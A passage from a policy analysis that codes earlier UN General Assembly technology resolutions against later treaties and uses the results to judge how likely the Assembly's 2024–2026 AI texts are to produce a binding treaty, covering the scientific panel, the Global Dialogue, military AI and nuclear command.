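Of the fourteen near-unanimous texts old enough to judge, five preceded a treaty, four had uptake only and five had neither. All the leading states joined two of the five treaties, the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only some joined the Law of the Sea Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty, and the states with the largest stocks of landmines stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty.

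Counting treaties therefore means giving equal weight to very different results, even within one field. In January 2000 the Outer Space Treaty had 95 parties and the Registration Convention only 43, according to the International Institute of Space Law's *Annual Report* (2000).

Mandates divide the cases more sharply. Three of the fourteen subjects had a clear mandate, and all three got a treaty. Another three had a partial mandate, and one of them got a treaty. Of the eight with no mandate, only landmines got a treaty, which states negotiated outside the UN. The two divided resolutions also carried clear mandates and ended in treaties, so all five clear mandates in the table produced a finished text, whether or not the Assembly was united.

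The size of the majority was a poor predictor of whether a treaty would follow. Two of the nine consensus texts preceded a treaty, compared with three of the five near-unanimous texts that went to a vote. The Acronym Institute recorded that in December 2006 the text on an arms race in space won more votes than the one on the arms trade, but only the arms trade text led to negotiations. Divided votes did not reliably lead to treaties either. The 1982 broadcasting principles and the 2005 cloning declaration split the Assembly, and neither produced a treaty.

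### Testing the predictions

The next table covers only the fourteen near-unanimous texts. Each cell gives the number of texts with a treaty, with uptake only and with neither, in that order. For mandates, "yes" means a clear mandate within ten years.

| Feature | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading states supported the text | 2–4–3 | – | 3–0–2 |
| Negotiating mandate | 3–0–0 | 1–0–2 | 1–4–3 |
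| Standing body | 3–2–4 | – | 2–2–1 |
| Precise rule | 2–1–1 | 2–2–1 | 1–1–3 |
| Verifiable | 2–3–1 | 3–0–1 | 0–1–3 |
| Military value already shown | 3–1–0 | 0–0–2 | 2–3–3 |
| Rival forum | 1–1–0 | 0–0–2 | 4–3–3 |

The prediction about mandates held up best. The chance that three texts picked at random from the fourteen would all be among the five with treaties is about 1 in 36.

Verifiability was associated with treaties in the expected direction. None of the four texts whose rules were hard to check preceded a treaty, while five of the other ten did. But that pattern would arise by chance about 1 time in 8, which is unremarkable when testing seven features. The biological weapons treaty, which is not in the table, is also a well-known exception, since its rules are hard to check.

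The votes of leading states did not predict treaties, which favours the sceptics' view that powerful states readily support texts that require little of them. Their votes were more informative about what happened afterwards. The two treaties that all the leading states joined both followed resolutions that they had all supported, and so did all four cases of uptake. The link with uptake makes sense because a norm without legal force depends on the states and companies that use the technology. However, the near-unanimous texts that all the leading states supported are exactly the ones the Assembly adopted by consensus, so the table cannot separate the effect of their support from the effect of consensus.

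Shaffer and Pollack based their prediction on whether powerful states want a binding rule, not on how they vote on a resolution. On outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted draft treaties, and the treaties followed quickly. This supports the prediction only weakly, because by the time two governments have submitted drafts, they have almost decided the outcome their support is meant to predict.

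Having a standing body made little difference to whether a subject got a treaty. Three of the nine subjects with a standing body got one, as did two of the five without. A standing body did not make uptake more common either. Some COPUOS texts were followed by a treaty, some by uptake and some by neither, and the Conference on Disarmament has long been deadlocked. In 2011 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a text expressing "grave concern" about the UN's disarmament bodies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly, Gravely Concerned about Status of UN Disarmament Machinery*.

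Precision helped slightly. Of the nine rules that were at least partly precise, two had neither a treaty nor uptake, compared with three of the five vague ones. The arms trade resolution was vague but still led to a treaty, because negotiators wrote the details later.

The prediction about military value was wrong. Treaties followed three of the four texts on weapons or methods that armed forces already relied on, a higher share than for texts on civilian technology. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and several large military powers stayed out of the other two treaties. Military value seems to have affected who joined and what they gave up more than whether a treaty existed.

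Rival forums had no consistent effect. Talks on weapons in space had rival forums and deadlocked, but the landmine treaty succeeded because its supporters left the existing forums. Both resolutions adopted by divided votes led to treaties despite competition from older arrangements.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives a similar list of conditions for arms control: clear limits, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value, some way to check compliance, and only a few states that need to agree. The last condition is not in the table but fits the cases well. The two treaties that all the leading states joined began as bargains in which the United States and the Soviet Union could settle most of the terms themselves.

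### What quantitative studies have found

No study appears to match General Assembly resolutions with later treaties and count how often a treaty follows a resolution. The closest test is from a different forum. *Decisions at the end of the world* (Van Elteren, 2026) traces 793 decisions that the parties to the Antarctic Treaty adopted by consensus between 1961 and 2025. Since 1995, the parties have used separate forms for binding "Measures" and non-binding "Resolutions". Van Elteren used language models to identify which decisions amended, replaced or revoked earlier ones, and a separate rule-based method found 92% of those links.

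None of the 174 Resolutions became a binding Measure. There were only 19 direct links between the forms in use since 1995, and 17 came from periodic clear-outs of old decisions. The other two were an administrative update and a request to approve a Measure. Van Elteren found little evidence that Antarctic governments use soft law to test rules before making them binding.

This is good evidence that hardening is not automatic, even when the same states meet regularly for decades. But 97% of the Measures concerned protected sites and similar places, so states may have used the two forms for different tasks. Van Elteren's method could also miss hardening, including the clearest case in the table. The 1967 space treaty recalls the 1963 declaration in its preamble but does not replace or revoke it, so under this method it would count as a reference rather than a direct link. Antarctic Measures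 did refer to or act on 23 different Resolutions, though most of the references between the two forms concerned two texts that had extended the protection of certain sites.

Deplano (2022), in *Unpacking the Practice of the General Assembly*, analysed seven decades of Assembly resolutions and votes and concluded that one cannot generalise about the legal significance of resolutions. In a companion chapter, *Revisiting the Concept of Legal Significance of Resolutions* (2022), Deplano argues that scholars pay too much attention to adoption and too little to what states do later, at home and internationally. The weak relationship between votes and treaties in the table is consistent with this.

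*Premises and Promises of International Law* (Milewicz, 2009) examined when 199 states ratified 34 agreements on human rights and basic legal rules. In a model covering 152 of those states from 1948 to 2000, powerful democracies ratified at about 2.1 times the rate of a state with median characteristics, and autocracies at about 0.8 times that rate. Milewicz calls these agreements "soft law", but they are binding treaties, so the study does not test whether non-binding resolutions come first. The pattern also may not apply to limits on technology, since the United States, the most powerful democracy, did not ratify three of the five treaties that followed near-unanimous resolutions.

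Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, found that global environmental agreements since 1950 were less likely to be hard law, in Abbott and Snidal's sense, when democracies made up a larger share of their members. They argue that democratic leaders avoid making demanding international promises because voters can punish them for breaking those promises. This could help explain why some democracies prefer resolutions, but the sample contains only treaties.

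In *Why international organizations commit*, Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues used policy decisions from 1980 to 2015 to distinguish deep commitment to a norm from shallow recognition of it. A similar distinction would improve research on resolutions, but they studied the policies of international organisations, not treaties between states.

The data for a direct study already exist. *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions, 1946-2014* (Warntjen) lists 17,359 resolutions, and a newer dataset, *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions*, has votes and subject categories for texts from the mid-1990s to January 2025. Researchers could take the first resolution on each new subject, code its features without knowing the outcome, and search treaty records for the following twenty years. They would have to compare the wording of each resolution and treaty by hand, which may be why nobody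 seems to have done such a study.

### What could be wrong with the counts

The most serious problem is selection. The fourteen texts are fewer than one in a thousand Assembly resolutions, and most are well known, so the share with treaties, 5 of 14, is probably too high. Other comparisons have the same problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, but states achieved substantial coordination on all three kinds of weapon. Without a case where coordination failed, one can't tell which dimensions mattered.

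Selection also makes negotiating mandates look more reliable than they are, because failed talks attract less attention. A mandate does not guarantee a treaty. In 1993 the Assembly called without a vote for a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, but more than thirty years later there is still no treaty.

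The cases are also not independent. Six of the fourteen texts came from COPUOS, so a change in that committee affects almost half the sample. Older texts also preceded treaties more often, with three of the four from before 1980 doing so but only two of the ten later ones. Bradley and colleagues describe non-binding agreements as increasingly overshadowing treaties in American practice. If other governments have made the same shift, recent resolutions may be less likely to become binding, whatever their features.

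Coding the features with the outcome already known is another source of error, and it makes them look more predictive than they were. The 1961 resolution on nuclear spread looks precise partly because the treaty used similar terms. Someone judging it at the time might have found it less precise, because the question of how NATO could share nuclear weapons was unsettled. The line between uptake and no effect is also uncertain. The United States had an open policy on satellite images before the 1986 principles, and the effect of the cyber norms on conduct is hard to establish. If both were recoded as "neither", only driftnets and debris would remain as cases of uptake.

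The final difficulty is that a mandate may only record a decision to make a treaty. Of the three clear mandates in the near-unanimous group, only the seabed mandate existed at the time of the original vote. The other two came years after the resolutions. The arms trade mandate of 2009 followed a change in US policy, and the nuclear mandate of 1965 came when both superpowers already wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. In cases like these, the desire for a treaty produced both the mandate and the treaty.

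Two closely divided votes suggest that a mandate to negotiate also has some effect of its own. The legal committee postponed the cloning talks by a single vote, and no convention followed. The 2019 vote started the cybercrime talks, and opponents who had wanted no treaty helped write one. Without that vote, there would probably be no UN cybercrime convention. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides on cloning disagreed about what to ban and might not have agreed on a convention even with a mandate.

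The next table repeats the count for near-unanimous texts, changing one doubtful decision at a time. In the last column, texts with a partial mandate count as having no mandate, except in the second row.

| Change | Treaties, all texts | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 5 of 14 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 11 |
| Partial mandates count as mandates | 5 of 14 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
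| Only mandates given with the resolution count | 5 of 14 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 13 |
| Landmines count as a failure, because Canada had already begun the process | 4 of 14 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 11 |
| Cyber norms count as leading to the Cybercrime Convention and its mandate | 6 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 10 |
| The 1993 text on nuclear material joins the sample | 5 of 15 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Missile tests (2022) and autonomous weapons (2023) join as failures | 5 of 16 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 13 |

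Treaties are more common with a mandate in every version, although the third row rests on a single case. The overall share varies more, rising to 43% (6 of 14) if the cyber norms count as a success. It falls to 19% (4 of 21) if landmines count as a failure and the sample includes the 1993 text, the two recent resolutions and the four other disarmament texts from 10 December 1996 that are not already in the table. Even 19% may be too high for Assembly resolutions on technology in general, since most of the sample is well-known cases. In every version, only two of the treaties have all the leading states as parties, and both date from the 1960s.

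## The AI resolutions of 2024 to 2026 and how they compare

From March 2024 to December 2025, the General Assembly adopted seven main texts on artificial intelligence, not counting those on autonomous weapons. The four on civilian AI passed without a vote, and the three on military AI passed with between two and nine votes against. None of the seven contains a negotiating mandate, the feature most closely associated with treaties in the earlier cases. The agreement behind these texts has weakened. The United States led the first text but has since voted against several UN decisions on AI, and in November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee split 79 to 57 on a Russian draft on civilian AI.

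### Two civilian resolutions in 2024

The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American text, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). The Assembly encouraged governments to regulate AI in ways that support innovation, to look for weaknesses in systems before anyone uses them, and to protect people from discrimination. It also called for money, training and technology for developing countries, so that AI could help them reach the UN's development goals for 2030.

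In its firmest sentence, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. But it did not name any such systems or say who should judge the risks. The European Union's AI Act, which received final approval two months later, bans specific uses, such as rating people by their behaviour (social scoring).

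Resolution 78/265 does not cover military AI. It also created no rules, no UN body and no process for drafting a treaty, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* points out. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title came from an executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The United States was therefore asking other governments to endorse an approach it already followed, much as it did with satellite images in 1986.

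China led the second text, resolution 78/311 of July 2024, and the United States supported it. It dealt with capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and research. The Assembly also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China can cite that phrase against American limits on advanced chip exports, but the text does not require any government to lift a restriction.

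Each power thus supported the other's resolution within four months, perhaps because neither text required them to change a policy. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the two were ready to agree on common rules.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to resolution 79/1. Russia had proposed an amendment to the resolution's main text against UN involvement in states' internal affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the whole resolution, including the compact, without a vote. The compact's main commitment on AI was to set up a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments.

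Working out the details took eleven months. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the Assembly created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but do not prescribe policy. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which produces a co-chairs' summary instead of a negotiated text. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

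This resolution had a more definite result than the two of 2024, because the Assembly can create UN bodies by its own decision. It could also appoint the panel despite one government's opposition. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members by a large majority, with the United States voting against (Associated Press, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, The Republic (2026) reported.

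*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, which appeared in July. The panel's experts found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. They also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise its work.

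A panel that makes no recommendations can still help to bring about a treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also avoids prescribing policy, published its first report in 1990. Within months, in December, the Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention, and governments finished the text in May 1992. But nobody has given negotiators a mandate for a treaty on AI.

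The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The co-chairs' summary covers unequal access to AI among countries, the protection of human rights and children, and calls for more investment in computing power and skills. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

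Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a poor sign for a restrictive treaty, since only governments can conclude one and many of them are more concerned about being left without the technology than about its safety. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

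In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights.

### Little trace in national law

Few if any national laws appear to have resulted from these resolutions. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, both before the Assembly first voted on AI in 2024. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, but its parliament had already considered AI bills for several years.

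Two of the largest AI jurisdictions have since become less strict. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so the American policy behind resolution 78/265 ended less than a year after the vote. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the European Union has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

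Many governments have AI strategies that match resolution 78/265, but the resolution is so broad that almost any strategy would. It would be stronger evidence that the resolution is becoming binding if a regulator made a requirement from it a condition of approval, as satellite regulators did with debris limits.

### The end of consensus on civilian AI

In late November 2026 Russia submitted a draft on AI governance to the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, which was due to go to the plenary in December.

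Little in the draft explains so many votes against it. It affirmed the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, supported the panel and the Dialogue, and repeated that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system. Most recorded objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

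The Russian deputy ambassador presented the vote as a victory for countries that want a digital future without foreign dictation. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the next Dialogue. The vote count was similar to the 79 to 60 by which the Assembly started the cybercrime negotiations in 2019. But the cybercrime text required a committee to write a treaty, whereas this one would only add to existing discussions.

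### The resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea lead the general text on military AI. In the first version, resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain, encouraged states to address its opportunities and risks, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It did not ban or limit any use of AI. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

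The main addition in 2025 was three days of informal talks. The text had 63 co-sponsors when the Dutch delegate introduced it, according to a United Nations transcript. The Arms Control Association gives the committee vote as 166–5–5, while *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) gives 163–5–5. United Nations coverage gives the plenary vote as 167–5–5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against what became resolution 80/58.

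States held the talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little beyond the value of further talks.

According to Klare, American forces had already used an AI system called Maven that year to help identify targets in Iran. Many participants in Geneva warned that such systems leave less time for human judgement and can raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths.

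On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third version with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). In three years the Assembly has moved from collecting views to informal talks and then to a more organised discussion. Support has held up, but the sponsors have not yet asked states to accept a limit.

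The text on nuclear command went further. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces its operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the plenary adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Only the nine nuclear-armed states could apply this rule, and six of them (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) voted against it.

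Several of the opponents had already made similar promises. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States declared that they would keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's text is wider because it covers command systems, which also include sensors and communication links that may run with little human involvement. A government could keep humans in control of the launch decision and still object to human oversight of the entire network. The vote shows that these states would not accept the Assembly's version of the limit, not that they intend to let software launch missiles.

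### Why the United States changed its vote

In 2025, the American delegation said that the general resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution's main new step was a three-day meeting, so the delegation must have been concerned about what might follow.

The change of president is the best explanation. The Biden administration wanted other countries to adopt American principles for AI, and in 2023 launched its own political declaration on the technology's military use. The Trump administration speaks of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI and treats international controls as an obstacle. American officials also opposed UN texts on space, small arms and development in the same period, so some of the votes on AI reflect wider hostility to UN agreements.

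Growing military use of AI probably strengthened the resistance but is less convincing as its cause, because the American armed forces had already used Maven for years when the United States voted "yes" in 2024. The resolution also changed too little between the two votes to explain the switch.

If the US switch followed an election, another election could reverse it, as happened with the arms trade talks in 2009. But even the Biden administration opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and it supported only AI texts that did not restrict American programmes. A new president might support consensus resolutions again but still reject a treaty.

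### Scoring the AI texts

The table scores the seven adopted texts by the same coding rules as the earlier cases. The leading states in civilian AI are the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power the panel measured. P again means "partly".

| Text | Plenary vote | Leading states | Mandate | Standing body | Precise | Verifiable | Military value | Rival forum | Closest earlier case |
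|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, trustworthy AI | Consensus | All | None | N | N | N | N | P | Benefits of space, 1996 |
| 78/311, capacity-building | Consensus | All | None | N | N | N | N | P | Benefits of space, 1996 |
| 79/1, Global Digital Compact | Consensus | All | None | P | N | N | N | Y | First cyber resolution, 1998 |
| 79/325, panel and Dialogue | Consensus | All | None | P | N | N | N | Y | Permanent cyber forum, 2025 |
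| 79/239, military AI | 159–2–5 | Split | None | N | N | N | Y | N | Arms trade, 2006 |
| 80/58, military AI | 167–5–5 | Split | None | N | N | N | Y | N | Arms trade, 2006 |
| Nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Six of nine opposed | None | N | P | N | P | N | Nuclear weapons use, 1961 |

Several of these scores are debatable. The scientific panel continues from year to year, but its members are experts rather than governments, so it is only partly a standing body. The Dialogue has just one more session. The "verifiable" score depends on the rule, and most of the texts contain no rule that anyone could check.

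The closest match for the first two resolutions is the 1996 declaration on sharing the benefits of space. It too passed without a vote after states with the technology had avoided firm commitments to those without it. The 1963 space declaration is a weaker match for 78/265, though supporters might prefer it because both leading powers backed each text. Unlike 78/265, the 1963 declaration clearly banned claims to territory, and COPUOS already existed to turn its principles into treaties.

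The arms trade resolution of 2006 gives more hope to supporters of a treaty on military AI. There, too, the Assembly began by asking the Secretary-General to collect views, and the United States, a leading arms exporter, voted against, but a later American president agreed to negotiate. However, the sponsors of that resolution, unlike those of the military AI resolutions, named a treaty as their goal from the start. What the military AI sponsors want states to agree on is also much less settled than the standards for arms exports were.

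The nuclear command resolution resembles the Assembly's 1961 declaration against using nuclear weapons. It passed by a far larger margin, but most nuclear-armed states again voted against it. The Assembly repeated the 1961 text for decades, but this did not create a rule that the International Court of Justice would recognise.

In the earlier comparison, only one of the eight near-unanimous resolutions without any mandate preceded a treaty. That sample favours well-known successes, so one in eight is probably too high a starting point for AI, but governments' current attention to AI makes a treaty more likely. A reasonable estimate is about a one in ten chance that any of these texts will lead to a worldwide treaty by the mid-2030s. This is a judgement from a small sample, and a single negotiating mandate would change it a great deal.

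### How far the earlier cases apply to AI

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments ran nearly all space activity in 1963 and controlled all nuclear weapons. A treaty between states could still cover AI developers. The space declaration dealt with private operators by making each state authorise and supervise its own companies, and governments could use the same method for AI.

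Unlike AI developers, space companies needed government permission from the beginning. The American order of June 2026 rules out licensing for AI, so the United States has no general permit that it could attach an international rule to. Companies have also gained a formal place in international discussions. Tanner and colleagues describe a new commission, launched with the UN's telecommunications agency, in which the heads of Nvidia and Amazon sit with heads of state. Their involvement could make rules more practical, but it also gives developers more chances to argue against rules that would cost them money.

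The speed of change is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison. The arms trade talks lasted six and a half years. If AI agents' capacity for software tasks kept doubling every four to seven months, it would double eleven to nineteen times during talks of that length. Detailed technical limits written at the start would probably be useless by the end.

This objection does not apply to every kind of rule. The ban on claiming the Moon did not depend on how rockets were designed, and a rule that a state answers for harm caused by its companies' AI would not depend on how a model works. Technical limits could go into an annex that a smaller body updates. The debris guidelines gave no numerical time limit, so they stayed usable when regulators tightened theirs.

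Verification is harder for AI than for most earlier technologies. AI is in the worst category for arms control under Vaynman and Volpe's two tests, because the same software can have civilian and military uses and it is spreading through entire economies. An inspector looking for a forbidden capability might have to examine a company's most valuable secrets. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model can also run it on ordinary rented computers.

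Training the largest models is easier to observe. It requires large data centres, specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and the panel's figures suggest that most of this equipment is in two countries. States might therefore be able to check compliance with a limit on large training projects, though not with a limit on what people do with a finished model. Even for training, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and governments have not yet agreed on a way to find out without exposing commercial or military secrets.

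The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for space during the Cold War, so rivalry between the United States and China, the usual reason for expecting no agreement on AI, need not prevent one. A field with two dominant powers may also be easier to regulate than one with twenty. But the space rules left existing programmes alone. Both the US and Chinese governments regard general progress in AI as a source of economic and military strength, so there are fewer limits they could accept without giving something up.

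They are also building separate organisations. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. At the UN, China continues to sponsor a text on access to technology for peaceful purposes. The plenary adopted it again in early December 2026, and Beijing used the occasion to criticise technological barriers, CGTN reported. A bargain is still possible, but each founder can promote its own rules through its own organisation without having to compromise.

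### A treaty from another forum

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a binding agreement, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, it is the first binding international agreement to regulate AI. Parties must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

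The Assembly's vote two months earlier cannot have produced this convention, because negotiators had started work on it in 2022. They worked in a committee with instructions to write a treaty, and the UN process has no such committee. The members of the Council of Europe took part, along with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part, and Russia had left the Council in 2022.

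The participants reached agreement partly by requiring less of the parties. The convention does not cover national defence, and each party can apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other measures. The United States signed in September 2024, but it is not bound by the terms unless it ratifies. Like the 2005 cultural diversity convention, the treaty is legally binding, but many of its duties are weak.

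The convention could still become a model, since countries outside Europe may join. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime spread this way and later influenced the UN treaty. Russia also proposed an alternative in response to it, and states that had no part in writing a European text on AI might do the same.

### A binding treaty or better soft law?

The strongest reason for a treaty is that if one government makes its developers delay a dangerous system, it may only hand the lead to a competitor abroad. Binding promises and inspections can ease this kind of prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors would also need a treaty, because a resolution cannot give them the right to enter a private data centre.

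Both the executive order behind the first AI resolution and American votes at the UN changed with the president. The United States would have found a ratified treaty harder to abandon, although governments do leave treaties, as five European countries did with the landmine ban.

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviour that no country should allow. Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the General Assembly, before she was appointed to the panel. The Assembly has not yet opened negotiations on such an agreement.

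Opponents doubt that anyone can write a good treaty yet. Experts disagree about which dangers are most serious and how to measure them, and the panel's co-chairs acknowledged that policymakers need evidence but may act too late if they wait until it is clear. A treaty written too early might restrict useful research and miss the real danger. The Trump administration also argues that international control would slow innovation. Some Western governments fear that others would use an AI treaty to justify censorship, and China's proposal to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI gives them some reason for that fear.

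Another objection is that the states most willing to sign do not have the most advanced systems. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out about nine tenths of the computing power in the panel's estimate. The treaty might still influence both countries through their access to other countries' markets, which is one way European law affects foreign companies.

Supporters of soft law think it offers an alternative to both a weak treaty and no rules. Governments can revise guidelines quickly, and companies can sign up to them directly. By May 2026 five leading American developers had voluntary agreements with a US government centre to test their models. Detailed testing standards might also do more for safety than a treaty of general principles.

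Voluntary arrangements work best when those who follow them benefit. Satellite operators limit debris partly to protect their own satellites, and AI companies want to avoid products that embarrass them or harm their customers. But AI companies have less reason to hold back a profitable system whose risks fall on everyone else. Voluntary schemes can also lose political support quickly. The G7 countries updated their reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but their leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted in June, according to Tanner and colleagues.

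Guidelines and national regulators can probably handle testing methods and product standards better than a treaty could. Soft law is unlikely to be enough for a limit that would put a power at a disadvantage if it complied and others did not, but treaties on such limits are also the hardest to conclude.

### What would change the odds

| Development | Effect on the chance of a treaty | Earlier case |
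|---|---|---|
| The Assembly gives a committee a mandate and lets it decide by majority vote | Large increase | Cybercrime, 2019 |
| The United States and China agree on a rule between themselves | Large increase | Outer space, 1963 |
| A new American administration agrees to negotiate | Increase | Arms trade, 2009 |
| Engineers find a way to check training without exposing secrets | Increase | Missile limits, 1970s |
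| An AI system clearly causes a disaster | Increase, mainly if a draft is ready | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| The Dialogue ends after its second session | Decrease | None |
| The Assembly repeats its texts without adding to them | Decrease | Arms race in space, since 1981 |
| Armed forces become more dependent on AI | Fewer leading states would join | Landmines, 1997 |

The first clear test will come in May 2027, when the second Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact coincide in New York. Governments could renew the Dialogue and ask it to produce agreed recommendations, though these would still fall short of a treaty. If the session again ends with only a co-chairs' summary, that would suggest most governments are content to keep talking. On military AI, if governments use the structured dialogue only to exchange views and don't take up a specific rule, the subject could follow the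 same path as autonomous weapons. The CNA report on November's autonomous weapons talks describes another agreement that left open whether any measures would be binding.

An AI disaster would not guarantee a treaty. After Chernobyl, governments could build on existing guidelines, but the UN has no comparable draft for AI. It might also be hard to prove that a model, rather than the person using it, had caused the harm.

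The most likely subject for a first worldwide treaty rule on AI may be its use by criminals. States found it easier to agree on cybercrime than on their own cyber operations, and a rule against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, for example, would not restrict intelligence agencies or armies. G7 leaders called for coordinated measures against such material in June 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge at the Dialogue the following month. Negotiators could add such a narrow rule to an existing convention without first agreeing on how to govern AI in general.
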